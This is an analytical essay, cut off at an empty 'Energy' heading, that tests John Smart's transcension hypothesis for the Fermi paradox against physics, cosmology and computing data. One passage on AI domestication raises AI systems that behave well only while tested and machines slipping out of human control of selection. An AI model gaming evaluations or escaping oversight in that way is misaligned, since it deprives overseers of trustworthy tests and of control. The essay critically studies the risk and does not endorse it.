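# The transcension hypothesis: John Smart's argument that advanced civilizations move into inner space

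## What the hypothesis says and why it treats the universe as a developing organism

The transcension hypothesis is John M. Smart's speculative explanation of why humans have found no sign of other civilizations. Smart, an American futurist and president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, presented it in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), an article in the journal Acta Astronautica. He argues that advanced civilizations move into "inner space", his name for the domain of very small scales of space, time, energy and matter, rather than destroying themselves or spreading between the stars. In his account, they end up in something like a black hole, where nobody outside can see them. He calls this process transcension.

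Smart wants to solve the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch where everybody was. The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, says a spacefaring civilization would need one million to a hundred million years to settle the Milky Way. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the median Earth-like planet in the galaxy is roughly 1.9 billion years older. That head start is 19 to 1,900 times as long as settlement would take. Yet nobody has found a visitor, a probe or a galaxy that someone has visibly re-engineered. People who work on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, mostly assume that at least some civilizations would travel or broadcast widely. Smart rejects this assumption, which he calls the expansion hypothesis.

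His argument has four links:

1. The universe develops, much as an embryo does, so some features of its future are predictable in outline.
2. One of those features is a trend towards computing that uses less space, time, energy and matter, which soon produces machine intelligence.
3. The physical limit of that trend is a black hole, or something close to one.
4. Civilizations on this path have little to gain from signalling or expanding, and may have ethical reasons to do neither.

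Smart's argument has to hold for nearly every advanced civilization. In his subtitle, he claims that they "invariably" leave the universe. In the abstract, he allows for brief broadcasts and some minor engineering by young civilizations in a few galaxies, and describes those who resist transcension for good as very rare. He cannot weaken the claim much further because of an objection that Eugen Leitl (2002) raised on a mailing list when an early version came out in 2002. Leitl argued that a single culture that stayed behind would multiply until it was detectable over very large distances.

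Ćirković turns the same worry into a general test. He argues that a good answer to Fermi's paradox should rest on a small number of causes and should not need many civilizations to do the same thing independently. One civilization destroying itself would not explain the paradox, and it would be a great coincidence if all of them did so for their own local reasons. An explanation in which every civilization happens to prefer inner space would fail in the same way. Smart avoids this problem by denying that preference has much to do with it. If transcension is a stage of growth that the universe imposes, a single cause acts everywhere.

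### Forerunners and versions

Ćirković credits the first answer of this kind to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian spaceflight pioneer, who was also the first to discuss the paradox in print. In 1933 Tsiolkovsky supposed that older civilizations had grown into a "superreason" with nearly godlike powers and interests that humans cannot conceive. Smart also points to science fiction by Vernor Vinge, Iain M. Banks and David Brin. His own writing on the idea starts around 2000, under the name "developmental singularity hypothesis". An article in the Journal of Evolution and Technology followed in 2002, and Giulio Prisco (2002), in *Practical Cosmology*, summarized it for a mailing list, writing that soon after a civilization can contact others or expand, it also learns how to leave, and does. Smart then wrote a long chapter, *Evo Devo Universe?* (2009), for a NASA volume, *Cosmos and Culture*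 (2009). Its editors, Steven Dick and Mark Lupisella, name expansion into the wider universe as one of the book's themes and call it "important, perhaps critical". Smart presented the hypothesis at a Royal Society conference in 2010, and the 2012 article grew out of that talk. The full text now online is a 2018 revision (version 4.7), but the argument from twins, the gene estimates and the references to fiction already appear in Smart (2011), *The Transcension Hypothesis*, which he released shortly before the journal version.

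### From identical twins to identical universes

Smart takes his vocabulary from evolutionary developmental biology, or "evo-devo", which studies how the growth of embryos and the evolution of species shape each other. In his usage, an evolutionary process is any change that is experimental, branching and unpredictable, while a developmental process is convergent, constrained and predictable, like the growth of an embryo into an adult. In the 2009 chapter, he writes "evo devo" without the hyphen to separate his "speculative philosophy and systems theory" from the biology, which he calls legitimate science.

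Identical twins show both processes at once. They share a genome, so their bodies go through the same stages in the same order, and both end up with a heart, a liver and two working eyes. But their fingerprints and the fine wiring of their brains differ.

Smart estimates that some 2–5% of the genes in complex organisms form a "toolkit" that directs development. These genes change very slowly, and creatures as distantly related as nematode worms and humans share them. The other 95–98% change faster and produce variety. In the slime mould Dictyostelium, for example, perhaps 2–3% of 13,000 genes (260 to 390) belong to the toolkit. The percentages matter less to Smart than the idea that a small conserved core can guide development despite a large amount of random variation.

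Smart then extends the twin comparison to two universes with exactly the same physical constants at the Big Bang. He infers that they would differ in all their particulars, such as which species arise and what each civilization knows, but would pass the same irreversible milestones, with deep similarities in how life, culture and technology unfold. He proposes that transcension is one of those milestones. His claim that advanced civilizations "invariably" move into inner space depends on this inference.

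Smart classes quantum mechanics and chaos as unpredictable, and conservation laws and the life cycles of stars as predictable. This sorting is reasonable, but being predictable is a much weaker property than being developmental. Two stars of the same type, which Smart uses as an example alongside the twins, go through the same stages because gravity and nuclear fusion force them to, not because of selection among their ancestors. An embryo is predictable because lineages whose embryos went wrong died out. If the universe is like an embryo, Smart can presume that long trends lead to a destination, but if it is like a star, only what physics forces will happen everywhere, and he has to show that physics forces transcension in particular.

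The constraint may also fail to apply to minds, where Smart needs it most. He published an essay on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, at the turn of 2021–22, and Alex Tolley, an associate editor of the site, responded in the comments. Tolley accepted that physics pushes unrelated animals towards the same shape, as with sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs. He doubted that anything comparable pushes minds together, except perhaps in the parts of them that deal with physics, logic and mathematics. Smart answered that development puts an "envelope" around random behaviour, just as police can forecast crime rates down to the city block although nobody can foresee an individual crime. This is a good reply about averages, but it does little to support "invariably", because a forecast of the average leaves room for outliers, and by Leitl's reasoning one outlier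 is enough to fill the sky.

The analogy also assumes that what holds for a whole organism holds for its parts. If the universe is the organism, a civilization is closer to a cell. Organisms reliably reach their milestones while losing huge numbers of cells. Smart himself remarks that about half of a person's brain cells disappear in the first five years as a normal part of maturing. On that model, a universe could develop on schedule even if half of its civilizations did something other than transcend.

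### Universes that reproduce

Embryos develop reliably because selection acted on a very long line of ancestors. A universe that arose only once would have no such history, so there would be no reason to expect it to follow a developmental programme. Smart therefore explicitly makes his argument conditional on the universe being a replicating system inside some larger environment.

The physicist Lee Smolin had already supplied such a theory, called cosmological natural selection, in a 1992 paper, "Did the Universe Evolve?", and a 1997 book, *The Life of the Cosmos*. Smithsonian magazine's *Earth's Organisms Developed Via Evolution* outlines the argument. John Wheeler and Bryce DeWitt had suggested that the singularity inside a black hole, the point where matter reaches infinite density, might expand into a new universe with its own physics. Smolin supposed that the new universe inherits its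 parent's physics with small changes. A universe whose physics yields many black holes then has many offspring, most of which resemble it. After enough generations, nearly all universes produce many black holes, including ours if it is typical.

The theory is neat but has large gaps. Nobody knows whether a black hole can produce a universe, or how the laws of physics would pass through one. The cosmologist Stephon Alexander, who likes the idea, says that answering the second question requires a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists do not yet have. The writer Julian Gough revived interest in the theory with a prediction he made days before the James Webb Space Telescope released its first data. He predicted that giant black holes had formed very early and driven the growth of the galaxies around them. The telescope did find galaxies and a massive black hole from surprisingly early in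 the universe's history. Gough calls this circumstantial evidence, and Alexander notes that standard cosmology may be able to explain it too.

Smolin also proposed a test based on neutron stars, the collapsed cores of dead stars. Above a certain mass, a neutron star collapses further into a black hole. If the constants of our universe are close to the best possible for making black holes, that threshold should be low. Smolin first put it at 1.6 times the mass of the Sun, and later allowed about 2. Astronomers have since measured the neutron star PSR J0740+6620 at 2.08 solar masses, with an uncertainty of 0.07, and PSR J0952−0607 at about 2.35, with an uncertainty of 0.17. These measurements rule out the original limit and cast doubt on the revised one, but the heavier star exceeds the revised limit by only about two standard errors, which is not enough to rule it out.

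Smart adds intelligence to this account. His 2012 abstract lists "universe replication" among the uses of black holes for advanced minds. If civilizations end by making black holes, a universe that produces civilizations leaves extra descendant universes. Selection could then gradually make the path from matter to mind to black hole dependable, giving the cosmos something like an embryo's developmental programme.

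One problem for this argument is that stars also produce black holes, without any help from intelligence. Dead stars have left an estimated hundred million black holes in the Milky Way. Suppose that a galaxy like ours raises a thousand civilizations and each leaves one black hole behind. Intelligence then adds one part in 100,000 to the universe's offspring. Selection can act on so small an advantage, but the favoured line would need about 69,000 generations to double its numbers relative to an otherwise identical rival, and random changes in the constants must not wipe out the gain before then. The advantage would be larger if each civilization made many black holes. Smart also imagines civilizations pooling what they have learned and carrying it into the next cycle, in which case the quality of the offspring might matter as well as the number. Both ideas are further assumptions, added to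 a theory of reproduction that is itself unproven.

### Do failures become rarer?

Smart also draws on the analogy to argue that a developing system fails less often as it matures, which he calls "developmental immunity." A newly fertilized egg, for example, is in much more danger than a healthy young adult. If civilizations develop, one as far along as ours should be past most of the danger and unlikely to go extinct. This would also rule out a rival explanation for the Fermi paradox, that most civilizations destroy themselves.

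In the Centauri Dreams discussion, Smart supports this with examples from history. He argues that the great extinctions destroyed most species but very little of life's genetic diversity, with the conserved developmental genes least affected, and that new variety followed each time. After Rome fell, others continued its technical progress, as monasteries spread useful arts and people built water wheels across Europe. He considers climate change a serious problem of adaptation but not a threat to human survival, because "we always adapt".

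Tolley thought this was survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by its survivors. He pointed out that genetic defects eliminate many embryos early, and those without defects go on to develop normally. Smart replied that he meant a survival curve, which shows how the chance of staying alive changes with age and includes the early deaths that survivorship bias leaves out. He granted that the removal of defective embryos and a real gain in stability as the organism's regulation matures could both play a part. He did not know which mattered more, but his intuition favoured the second.

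A small calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose half the embryos in a group have a 50% risk of dying at each stage, the other half have a 1% risk, and no embryo's risk ever falls. The share of surviving embryos that die is 25.5% at the first stage, 17.4% at the second, 11.0% at the third and 6.6% at the fourth. This curve has the shape Smart describes, but it falls because the fragile embryos die off, not because any embryo matures.

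In the second round, Tolley brought up the wartime bombers that returned full of holes. The armour belonged where these aircraft had no holes, because aircraft hit in those places had not returned. Tolley credited this insight to Freeman Dyson, though most accounts credit the statistician Abraham Wald. Smart suspected that they were talking past each other, and he had a point about embryos, since doctors can follow many pregnancies, count the losses and plot the curve. Nobody has such a curve for civilizations, because the only known case is still in progress and the people describing it are part of it.

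Even if the curve is accurate, it would not settle how safe humanity is. Smart says that organisms eventually become too rigid, then brittle, and fail, so a reader who accepts the analogy still has to work out whether our civilization is early or late in its life.

The problem is worse for the historical evidence. Ćirković notes that natural disasters may be more frequent than Earth's past suggests, in which case humans have survived so far by luck and can't count on it continuing. Observers will never find in their own past a catastrophe bad enough to have prevented them from existing, however common such catastrophes are. With Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, he later named this effect the "anthropic shadow". If a thousand planets each face a 20% chance of sterilization in each of ten successive eras, about 107 will survive. Their inhabitants will all look back on ten eras without a sterilizing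 disaster, but each planet will still face a 20% chance of one in the next era. On a second set of planets where the danger had faded away, the survivors' records could look the same.

Some evidence escapes the shadow. Disasters too small to wipe out observers leave an unbiased record, and so do craters on the Moon, which had no inhabitants. Philosophers also disagree about how far the effect reaches. Someone who counts her own existence as evidence can reply that survival was certain on the safe planet but had only about an 11% chance on the dangerous one, so her survival favours safety by about nine to one. That reply helps Smart a little, but it supports low risk in general and gives no special support to the claim that risk falls because civilizations mature.

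Smart and Tolley also disagreed about what to assume when nobody knows the mechanism. Toby Tyrrell, in *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, gave thousands of simulated planets random climate feedbacks and checked which of them stayed habitable for three billion years. Earth stayed habitable that long even though the Sun grew 30% brighter and Earth's climate could have frozen over within a million years, and Tyrrell attributed this partly to chance. Tolley (2021), in *Are Planets with Continuous Surface Habitability Rare?*, had discussed Tyrrell's paper and run its code, and Smart objected to the assumption that feedbacks have no built-in tendency towards stability. Tolley also expected real climates to be more stabilizing than Tyrrell's simulated ones, but he defended randomness as the baseline that any claim of hidden order has to beat. Smart replied that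 a developing universe needs a different mathematics, which he expects biology and the study of networks to provide in the coming decades.

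## The trend towards denser computing and the arrival of machine intelligence

The second step in Smart's argument is a trend he calls STEM compression, after space, time, energy and matter, a term he was already using in his 2009 chapter. He claims that the leading systems of each era use less of all four for each computation than earlier ones did. He considers this trend development, meaning a path that every civilization follows, and thinks it ends only when physical limits prevent anything denser from being built.

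Smart's evidence for the trend in space is that the most complex systems arise in ever smaller regions: first galaxies, then planets, then cities, and now computer chips. But the series depends on which systems are chosen. A chip needs power, cooling and often thousands of other chips around it, so the series could just as well end with the data centre, which can cover more ground than an early town.

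Smart points out that major novelties follow each other faster and faster. In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2014) dates australopithecines to about 3 million years ago, hunter-gatherers to 300,000, farmers to 10,000 and industrial societies to 200. Some of this acceleration may be only apparent, because the people who draw up such lists know the recent past in more detail and divide it more finely.

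Chaisson also supplies the evidence on energy. *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems* (2015) defines energy rate density as the energy that passes through each kilogram of a system each second. The Sun's is only 0.0002 watts per kilogram because the Sun is so heavy. A human body's is about 2, and human society's is about 50. The figure for society divides all the energy people use by the weight of their bodies alone, and including their buildings, roads and vehicles would lower it sharply. Smart puts the energy rate density of a computer chip at about ten million times that of a human brain.

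The ten million figure depends on how much of the machine one weighs. A brain uses about 20 watts and weighs about 1.4 kilograms, which makes 14 watts per kilogram. Intel's Core i7-3770K, a desktop processor from 2012, draws up to 77 watts through about 0.3 grams of silicon, nearly 20,000 times the brain's figure. The ratio reaches ten million only if one counts just the top 1.5 micrometres or so of the silicon, where the transistors are, while still weighing the whole brain. Whole computers have values close to the brain's. Chaisson gives 6.4 watts per kilogram for ENIAC, a room-sized American computer of the 1940s, and 28 for a MacBook. Modern military jets reach about 10,000, far more than any laptop. Chaisson accepts that result and warns that he is proposing a measure of complexity, not necessarily of intelligence, but Smart's argument needs a measure of intelligence.

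Smart's evidence on matter is much better. The physicist Seth Lloyd notes in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that engineers went from storing about one bit per square centimetre to one per square micrometre in the half-century to 2000, a hundred-million-fold increase in density. They still used billions of electrons for each bit, while experimental quantum computers already stored bits on single atoms.

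All of these curves must flatten at some point, but Smart argues that when one technology levels off, a denser one replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Chaisson likewise suspects that his long curve is a sum of many S-shaped ones. The history of computing supports Smart's argument. Moore's law, the doubling of computing power roughly every two years, has outlasted several predictions of its end. Lloyd writes in *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?* that in the early 1970s people thought no one could make components smaller than ten micrometres.

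But a denser technology doesn't always replace one that has levelled off. Chaisson thinks engines and aircraft are already levelling off, and no denser kind of airliner has followed. Smart's answer also sets no deadline, so a believer can explain any plateau by saying that the next technology is late. Lloyd calls Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", which is very different from calling it a stage in the growth of the universe.

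### Two ways to rank a civilization

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by the total energy they use. A Type I civilization uses about 4×10¹² watts, roughly humanity's level. Type II uses 4×10²⁶ watts, the output of a star like the Sun, and Type III uses 4×10³⁷, the output of a galaxy. Kardashev extrapolated the growth of energy use and expected humans to reach Type II in 5164.

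The cosmologist John Barrow took the opposite approach in a 1998 book, ranking civilizations by the smallest things they can manipulate. The philosopher Clément Vidal (2011) compares the two scales in *Black Holes*. Barrow's scale starts with objects about our own size and goes down through genes, molecules, atoms, atomic nuclei and elementary particles. The final level, Omega, is control over the structure of space-time, at about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Barrow put humanity at the fourth level, atoms.

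Smart prefers Barrow's scale because a civilization could climb to the top of it without using the energy of a star. As Centauri Dreams puts it, a civilization that moves up this scale begins to "effectively disappear". Vidal adds that small technology is cheaper and easier to control, and that the speed of light doesn't slow it down. There is also more room to go smaller, since about 35 powers of ten separate a human from the smallest meaningful length, while about 27 separate a human from the observable universe. However, nobody has found any structure in the last 17 of those 35, below the scale of elementary particles, so about half of inner space may be empty.

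The scale also doesn't match the order in which humans learned these skills. Physicists split atomic nuclei in the 1930s and biologists first spliced genes in the 1970s, even though genes are three levels lower on the scale. Barrow's levels rank things by size and are not evidence that civilizations pass through a fixed sequence of stages.

### Less energy per operation, more energy overall

Smart's energy evidence mixes two quantities. Chaisson measures how much energy flows through each kilogram, while STEM compression is about how much energy each computation takes. A simple identity connects them:

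energy per operation = (power per kilogram) ÷ (operations per second per kilogram)

Smart expects energy per operation to fall while power per kilogram rises. Both can happen only if operations per kilogram grow faster than power per kilogram.

In computers, power density and energy efficiency have risen together. From ENIAC to the MacBook, power per kilogram rose about 4.4 times. Over the same era, the energy needed per operation halved every 1.57 years, a trend known as Koomey's law, which Anders Sandberg cites in *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016). Over fifty years, that pace reduces the energy per operation by a factor of nearly four billion, so operations per kilogram must have grown about 17 billion times. *Free Energy Rate Density and Self-organization in Complex Systems* (Georgiev, Gombos and colleagues, 2015) reports that both trends held in Intel processors from 1982 to 2012,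 using a chip's area as a stand-in for its weight. The study covers only desktop and laptop chips, because some phone and tablet chips run slower to save energy and fall below the trend line. The link between the two trends is therefore weakest in chips designed with the most emphasis on saving energy.

In principle, efficient computing does not require a high flow of energy. Lloyd explains that a computer need not give off any heat if it never erases information. A civilization that cared only about efficiency might run its machines slowly and keep them cool, with hardly any energy flowing through each kilogram.

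STEM compression is a claim about each computation, but a civilization fades from view only if its total energy use stays low. Vidal, who shares much of Smart's outlook, points out that humans have used more energy even as they have become steadily more efficient. In his view, efficiency limits a civilization's energy use only where energy is scarce.

The history of energy use supports Vidal. By Chaisson's estimates, a hunter-gatherer used about 0.2 kilowatts, and a person in a developed country now uses about 12.5. ENIAC drew 50 kilowatts, while Titan, a leading supercomputer of the early 2010s, drew 8.2 megawatts, or 164 times as much, even though each operation used far less energy. Chaisson adds that efficiency can itself increase consumption, as when people drive fuel-efficient cars more.

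Figures that Smart himself quotes for AI support the same conclusion. In an essay on living with AI, Smart (2026) cites an estimate by the research organization Epoch AI that computing on large, centralized AI platforms grows fivefold a year. Under Koomey's law, operations per joule grow by only about 55% a year. At those rates, the platforms' electricity use would more than triple every year.

No planet can support that kind of growth for long, because all the energy ends up as heat. Chaisson calculates that if non-renewable energy use keeps growing by even 2% a year, the heat will warm Earth by 3°C in about 280 years, not counting greenhouse warming. A civilization that reached this limit could stop growing, as Smart's argument requires, or it could start to expand by moving its computers into space.

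### Where the 250 to 600 years come from

Smart expects a civilization like ours to reach the physical limit of the trend in 250 to 600 years.

The figure of 250 years appears in Lloyd's article. He calculated that a one-kilogram computer using all the energy in its mass could perform about 5×10⁵⁰ operations per second. Computers at the time performed about 10¹⁰. Closing that gap would take about 135 doublings, or about 250 years at slightly less than two years each. Lloyd thought it "highly unlikely" that Moore's law would last that long. His limit also depends on energy rather than size, so it is the same whether the kilogram fills a litre, at about the density of water, or is compressed into a black hole.

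The figure of 600 years comes from the expansion of the universe. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, start from the fact that this expansion is accelerating, which carries distant matter permanently out of reach. They imagine self-replicating machines that fly outwards at nearly the speed of light, turn the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. Even these machines would collect only about 3.5×10⁶⁷ joules. The acceleration also gives space a minimum temperature, which sets a minimum energy for processing each bit. Dividing the total energy by this minimum gives 1.35×10¹²⁰ bits that could be processed over the whole of the future. Reaching that number from one bit takes 399 doublings, or about 600 years at 18 months each, which is presumably how they reached their figure. Lloyd, in *The Computational Universe*, also arrives at 600 years, as the time by which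 Moore's law would need all the matter and energy in the universe.

Krauss and Starkman call their figure a maximum, and no civilization could get near it in 600 years, because its machines would have travelled at most 600 light years by then, a tiny part of the distance they would need to cover. They also assume that the civilization spreads as fast as physics allows, whereas Smart says advanced civilizations do not.

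Forecasting how small components will get requires a different calculation. If the number of components on a given area keeps doubling every two years, their width halves every four. Shrinking from 10 nanometres to 10⁻³⁵ metres would take about 90 halvings, or 360 years, which happens to fall within Smart's range. But the components would be smaller than an atom in less than 30 years, and nobody knows how to build components that small.

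### Minds that can keep shrinking

Human brains cannot carry the trend that far, because they evolve slowly and have to fit inside a skull. Smart therefore gives a central role to the technological singularity, by which he means the arrival of machine intelligence that generally surpasses humans. Postbiological minds, which run on machines, could redesign themselves and keep getting denser long after biological brains have stopped. Without them, STEM compression would describe only the electronics of one species. It is hard to say how far machines already surpass brains in efficiency, because, as Sandberg warns, one can get any figure for a brain's energy use per operation by choosing how many operations to credit it with.

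Chaisson, whose measurements Smart relies on, considers the singularity much less significant than Smart does. He thinks it is real and approaching, but he finds no sign in his data that it will be unique, and he compares it to the origin of language and of life. His data are compatible with Smart's developmental reading, but he does not share it. He considers evolution unpredictable even in principle, and in his later review he denies that the rise in complexity shows any purpose or plan.

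In the 2026 essay, Smart argues that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, has begun. He cites OpenAI's statement that a version of its model GPT-5.3-Codex helped to debug its own training. This doesn't frighten him, because he thinks people are domesticating AI as they once domesticated animals, by retiring the systems that cooperate badly and using other AI systems to check for bias and deception. He also argues that the forces that make AI more capable make it more accountable, since rogue or unreliable systems are no use to the wider network. He believes that ethics is already emerging in groups of AI systems, as it once did in groups of humans.

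The transcension hypothesis depends on ethics growing with intelligence everywhere, because moral restraint is one of Smart's reasons for the silence of advanced civilizations. Otherwise, some of the most capable minds in the galaxy might have no scruples about filling it.

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, published in 2012 and not written in response to Smart, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A superhuman mind could devote itself to the welfare of others or to making paperclips. If Bostrom is right, intelligence alone does not produce ethics. Smart can accept that and still be right about AI, because his essay relies on selection, which could make ethical minds common even if unethical ones are possible.

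Selection, however, acts on behaviour that the selectors can see. A system that behaves well only during tests will still pass them, and if other AI systems run the tests, someone has to be able to trust those too. Domestication also teaches an animal to get on with its owners, but not necessarily with strangers, and a good guard dog is hostile to them. An AI that is an excellent partner to humans might likewise care nothing for life around other stars, where Smart's argument depends on it showing restraint. Once machines no longer depend on their makers, people will also lose control of the selection, and the systems that gather the most energy and matter could outgrow the rest.

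Smart proposes a "95/5 Rule", by which about 95% of any complex system looks random and locally controlled, and only 5% looks predictable and centrally controlled. He expects a healthy AI network to follow this rule, with millions of personal AI systems pushing back whenever a large central one overreaches. This raises a further difficulty for the transcension hypothesis, because a civilization organized this way would contain a huge number of independent actors. Unless the predictable 5% could restrain the others, each would have to decide for itself not to expand.

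## Black holes as places to compute, to wait and to meet

The third link in Smart's argument is that ever denser computing ends in a black hole, or in something close to one. In his 2012 abstract, he suggests that black holes may be ideal for computing, learning, "forward time travel", harvesting energy and merging civilizations. Physics supports some of these uses much better than others, and the uses require black holes of very different sizes.

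### Computing

Lloyd's limit of about 5×10⁵⁰ operations per second for one kilogram comes from quantum mechanics. To flip a bit, a physical system must move from one state to a clearly distinguishable one. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to do this, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, so a computer can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. The size of the machine does not appear in the formula, so compression adds no speed. Dividing the same energy among more processors doesn't help either, because each one runs more slowly.

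Compression does improve communication within a computer. In a one-litre computer running as fast as physics allows, a signal takes about ten billion times as long to cross the machine as a bit takes to flip. In a black hole the two times are about equal, so every bit can affect every other in roughly one operation. This helps with problems in which each step depends on the last. For problems that split into independent parts, Lloyd recommends spreading the energy over a larger volume.

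A small mass can store less information as a black hole than as ordinary matter. A kilogram in a litre could hold about 2×10³¹ bits, if someone could turn all of it into radiation at some 600 million degrees and still control it. The same kilogram could hold only about 4×10¹⁶ bits as a black hole. But a black hole's capacity grows with the square of its mass, while the capacity of matter at a fixed density grows only in proportion to mass. On these figures, the black hole holds more above about 6×10¹⁴ kilograms, the mass of an asteroid seven kilometres across. A black hole with the mass of the Sun could hold about 1.5×10⁷⁷ bits, compared with 4×10⁶¹ for the same mass at the density of water.

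A black hole's memory grows faster than its mass, but its operations per second grow only in proportion to its mass, so each bit in a larger hole can flip fewer times a second. In the hole of solar mass, each bit could flip about 7,000 times a second, compared with 10¹⁹ times in the one-litre computer.

It is also unclear who would need so much memory in so little space. Hippke (2019), in *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions*, allows 10¹⁵ bits for a human brain and 10²⁵ for all the brains on Earth. Molecular storage could hold the data from all of them in about 100 grams, whereas a one-kilogram black hole could hold the data from about 40.

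### Getting the answers out

According to general relativity, nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon, its outer boundary, can return. The only known way a black hole might output the result of a computation is through Hawking radiation, a faint glow that quantum theory predicts black holes emit as they slowly evaporate. Lloyd imagines a user who arranges matter to encode a problem, lets it collapse into a black hole, and reads the answer from subtle correlations in the radiation. This requires information to survive inside the hole and come out in altered form. Work in string theory suggests that it does, but nobody has observed Hawking radiation from a black hole.

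Even if the scheme works, it is very slow for large black holes. The physicist Don Page argued in 1993 that information starts to come out only when a hole is about half evaporated, and the time this takes grows with the cube of the mass.

| Mass of the black hole | Memory (bits) | Approximate wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilogram | 4×10¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁹ seconds |
| 1,200 tonnes | 5.5×10²⁸ | 1 second |
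| The Sun | 1.5×10⁷⁷ | 10⁶⁷ years |
| 4 million Suns (the Milky Way's central hole) | 2×10⁹⁰ | 10⁸⁷ years |

The black holes with enormous memories are therefore useless to anyone outside who wants a result. A black hole with the Sun's mass is not shrinking yet, because it is colder than the radiation left over from the Big Bang and so absorbs more energy than it emits.

Dvali and Osmanov (2023), in *Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations*, conclude that a civilization would build many small black holes rather than a few large ones. Ten small holes store ten times as much information as one, with the same wait for an answer. Merging the ten would create a hole that stores a hundred times as much as one small hole, but the wait would be a thousand times as long. To give answers within about a second, each hole should weigh about 1,200 tonnes.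 Making one would take roughly the energy that sunlight delivers to Earth in a week, concentrated in a region hundreds of thousands of times narrower than a proton. The builders would probably have to do this by colliding particles at extreme energies.

Each of these computers would give off about 5×10²² watts, partly as neutrinos, which pass through almost any shield. The neutrinos would have energies near 48 trillion electronvolts, more than three times the energy of a collision in the Large Hadron Collider. A civilization that used the whole output of a star like the Sun could power about 7,700 of these black holes at once. Smart's hypothesis requires black holes to hide civilizations, but the ones best suited to fast computing would radiate strongly, which is why Dvali and Osmanov propose looking for them.

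Dvali and Osmanov expect every sufficiently advanced civilization to end up using black holes, because no other object of the same size can store as much information. They allow that other systems, perhaps including specially prepared clouds of cold atoms, could use the same storage mechanism less efficiently. Their argument is strong if a civilization is short of space, but much weaker if it is short of matter. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could store about 10²⁵ bits, one on each atomic nucleus. At that rate, 1,200 tonnes would hold about 200 times as much as Dvali and Osmanov's one-second hole, and wouldn't evaporate. The hole would still be far faster than ordinary matter, which Lloyd estimates could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram. A civilization that needs great speed might therefore want black holes, but one that can wait and has a mostly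 empty galaxy around it has little reason to use them.

### Waiting

Smart's "forward time travel" relies on time dilation, the slowing of clocks deep in a gravitational field compared with clocks far away. Suppose an observer hovers at a distance r from the centre of a black hole that does not spin, and that the horizon has radius r_s. Her clock then runs at this fraction of the rate of a distant clock:

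√(1 − r_s/r)

At r = 1.0001 r_s, the ratio r_s/r is about 0.9999, so the fraction is about √(1 − 0.9999), or 0.01. One year for her is about 100 years for everyone far away. She can make the factor as large as she likes by moving closer.

To hover at that distance from the Milky Way's central black hole, she would need a thrust of nearly 40 million times Earth's gravity. Light also gains energy as it falls toward the black hole, so the background radiation, now at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, would reach her at about 270 degrees above it, close to the freezing point of water.

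An observer who falls in, by contrast, does not see the rest of history rush past. People often think she does, because to a distant watcher she seems to slow down and freeze at the horizon. But she crosses the horizon after a finite time on her own clock, and light that leaves the outside world too late never catches up with her. If she fell from rest far away, light from directly behind her arrives at half its original frequency as she crosses, so she sees distant clocks running slow. In the Milky Way's central black hole, she would reach the singularity at most about a minute after crossing the horizon.

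The equations for an idealized spinning black hole allow one exception. They contain a second, inner horizon, where a falling observer would see the whole future of the outside universe in an instant. Vidal mentions proposals to use such effects for "hypercomputers", which could solve problems that no ordinary computer can. But radiation falling in would gain unlimited energy at the inner horizon, and most physicists expect this to destroy the horizon.

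Orbiting avoids both the thrust and the fall, but orbits around a black hole that doesn't spin slow time very little. At the closest stable circular orbit, which is at three times the horizon radius, one year is about 1.4 years far from the hole. If the hole spins fast in the same direction as the orbit, stable orbits reach much closer to the horizon, which is why Smart turns to fast-spinning holes in the 2018 revision. But Kip Thorne calculated in 1974 that a hole feeding on a disc of gas stops spinning up at about 99.8% of the maximum spin. The closest stable orbit around such a hole slows time by a factor of about 11. A factor of 100 would require a spin within about three parts in a million of the maximum, so a civilization would probably have to spin the hole up itself.

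Postbiological minds would have a far easier way to shorten the wait. Hippke points out that a mind running on a computer can change its sense of time by changing the computer's clock speed, or hibernate and notice no wait at all. Either method has the same effect as the black hole and can be reversed at any moment. With or without the black hole, the civilization gains no extra thinking time, and anyone who stays awake outside gets a hundred years of progress for each year the civilization experiences.

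### Meeting

Smart also argues that all the matter in a galaxy ends up in black holes that merge, so civilizations inside them would eventually meet without traveling between the stars.

Adams and Laughlin, in *A Dying Universe*, expect most of the galaxy's stars to drift off into intergalactic space. Stars exchange energy when they pass close to each other, and over time most of them gain enough speed to escape. Very roughly, 1–10% fall into the central black hole, which grows to between one and ten billion solar masses. Orbiting stars also lose energy through gravitational waves, which would eventually carry everything to the centre, but this takes about 10²⁴ years. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimate that the scattering takes about 10¹⁹ years, so the galaxy would lose most of its stars long before gravitational waves could gather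 them.

Smart could reply that heavy objects tend to sink while light ones escape, so a civilization in a large black hole would have better odds than an average star. Adams and Laughlin do expect this sorting on the scale of superclusters, with the giant black holes from dead galaxies drifting inwards, but they also expect many of these holes to escape. They wrote before the 1998 discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating. Sandberg and colleagues cite an estimate that typical galaxy clusters will be cut off from each other after about 120 billion years, so civilizations in different clusters could not meet after that.

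A civilization that wanted to meet others could also travel to the galactic centre. This would work much better than drifting, but the civilization would have to cross up to tens of thousands of light years of outer space, in which it is supposed to have lost interest.

The wait is also a problem, because a dilation factor of 100 only shortens 10¹⁹ years to 10¹⁷ for those waiting. Going inside the horizon does not help. Even in a hole of ten billion solar masses, the longest possible fall to the singularity takes less than two days, so according to general relativity, anyone who went in before a merger would have reached the singularity long before it happened. A theory of quantum gravity might revise this account of the singularity, but under current theory any meeting would have to take place outside the horizon.

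### Energy

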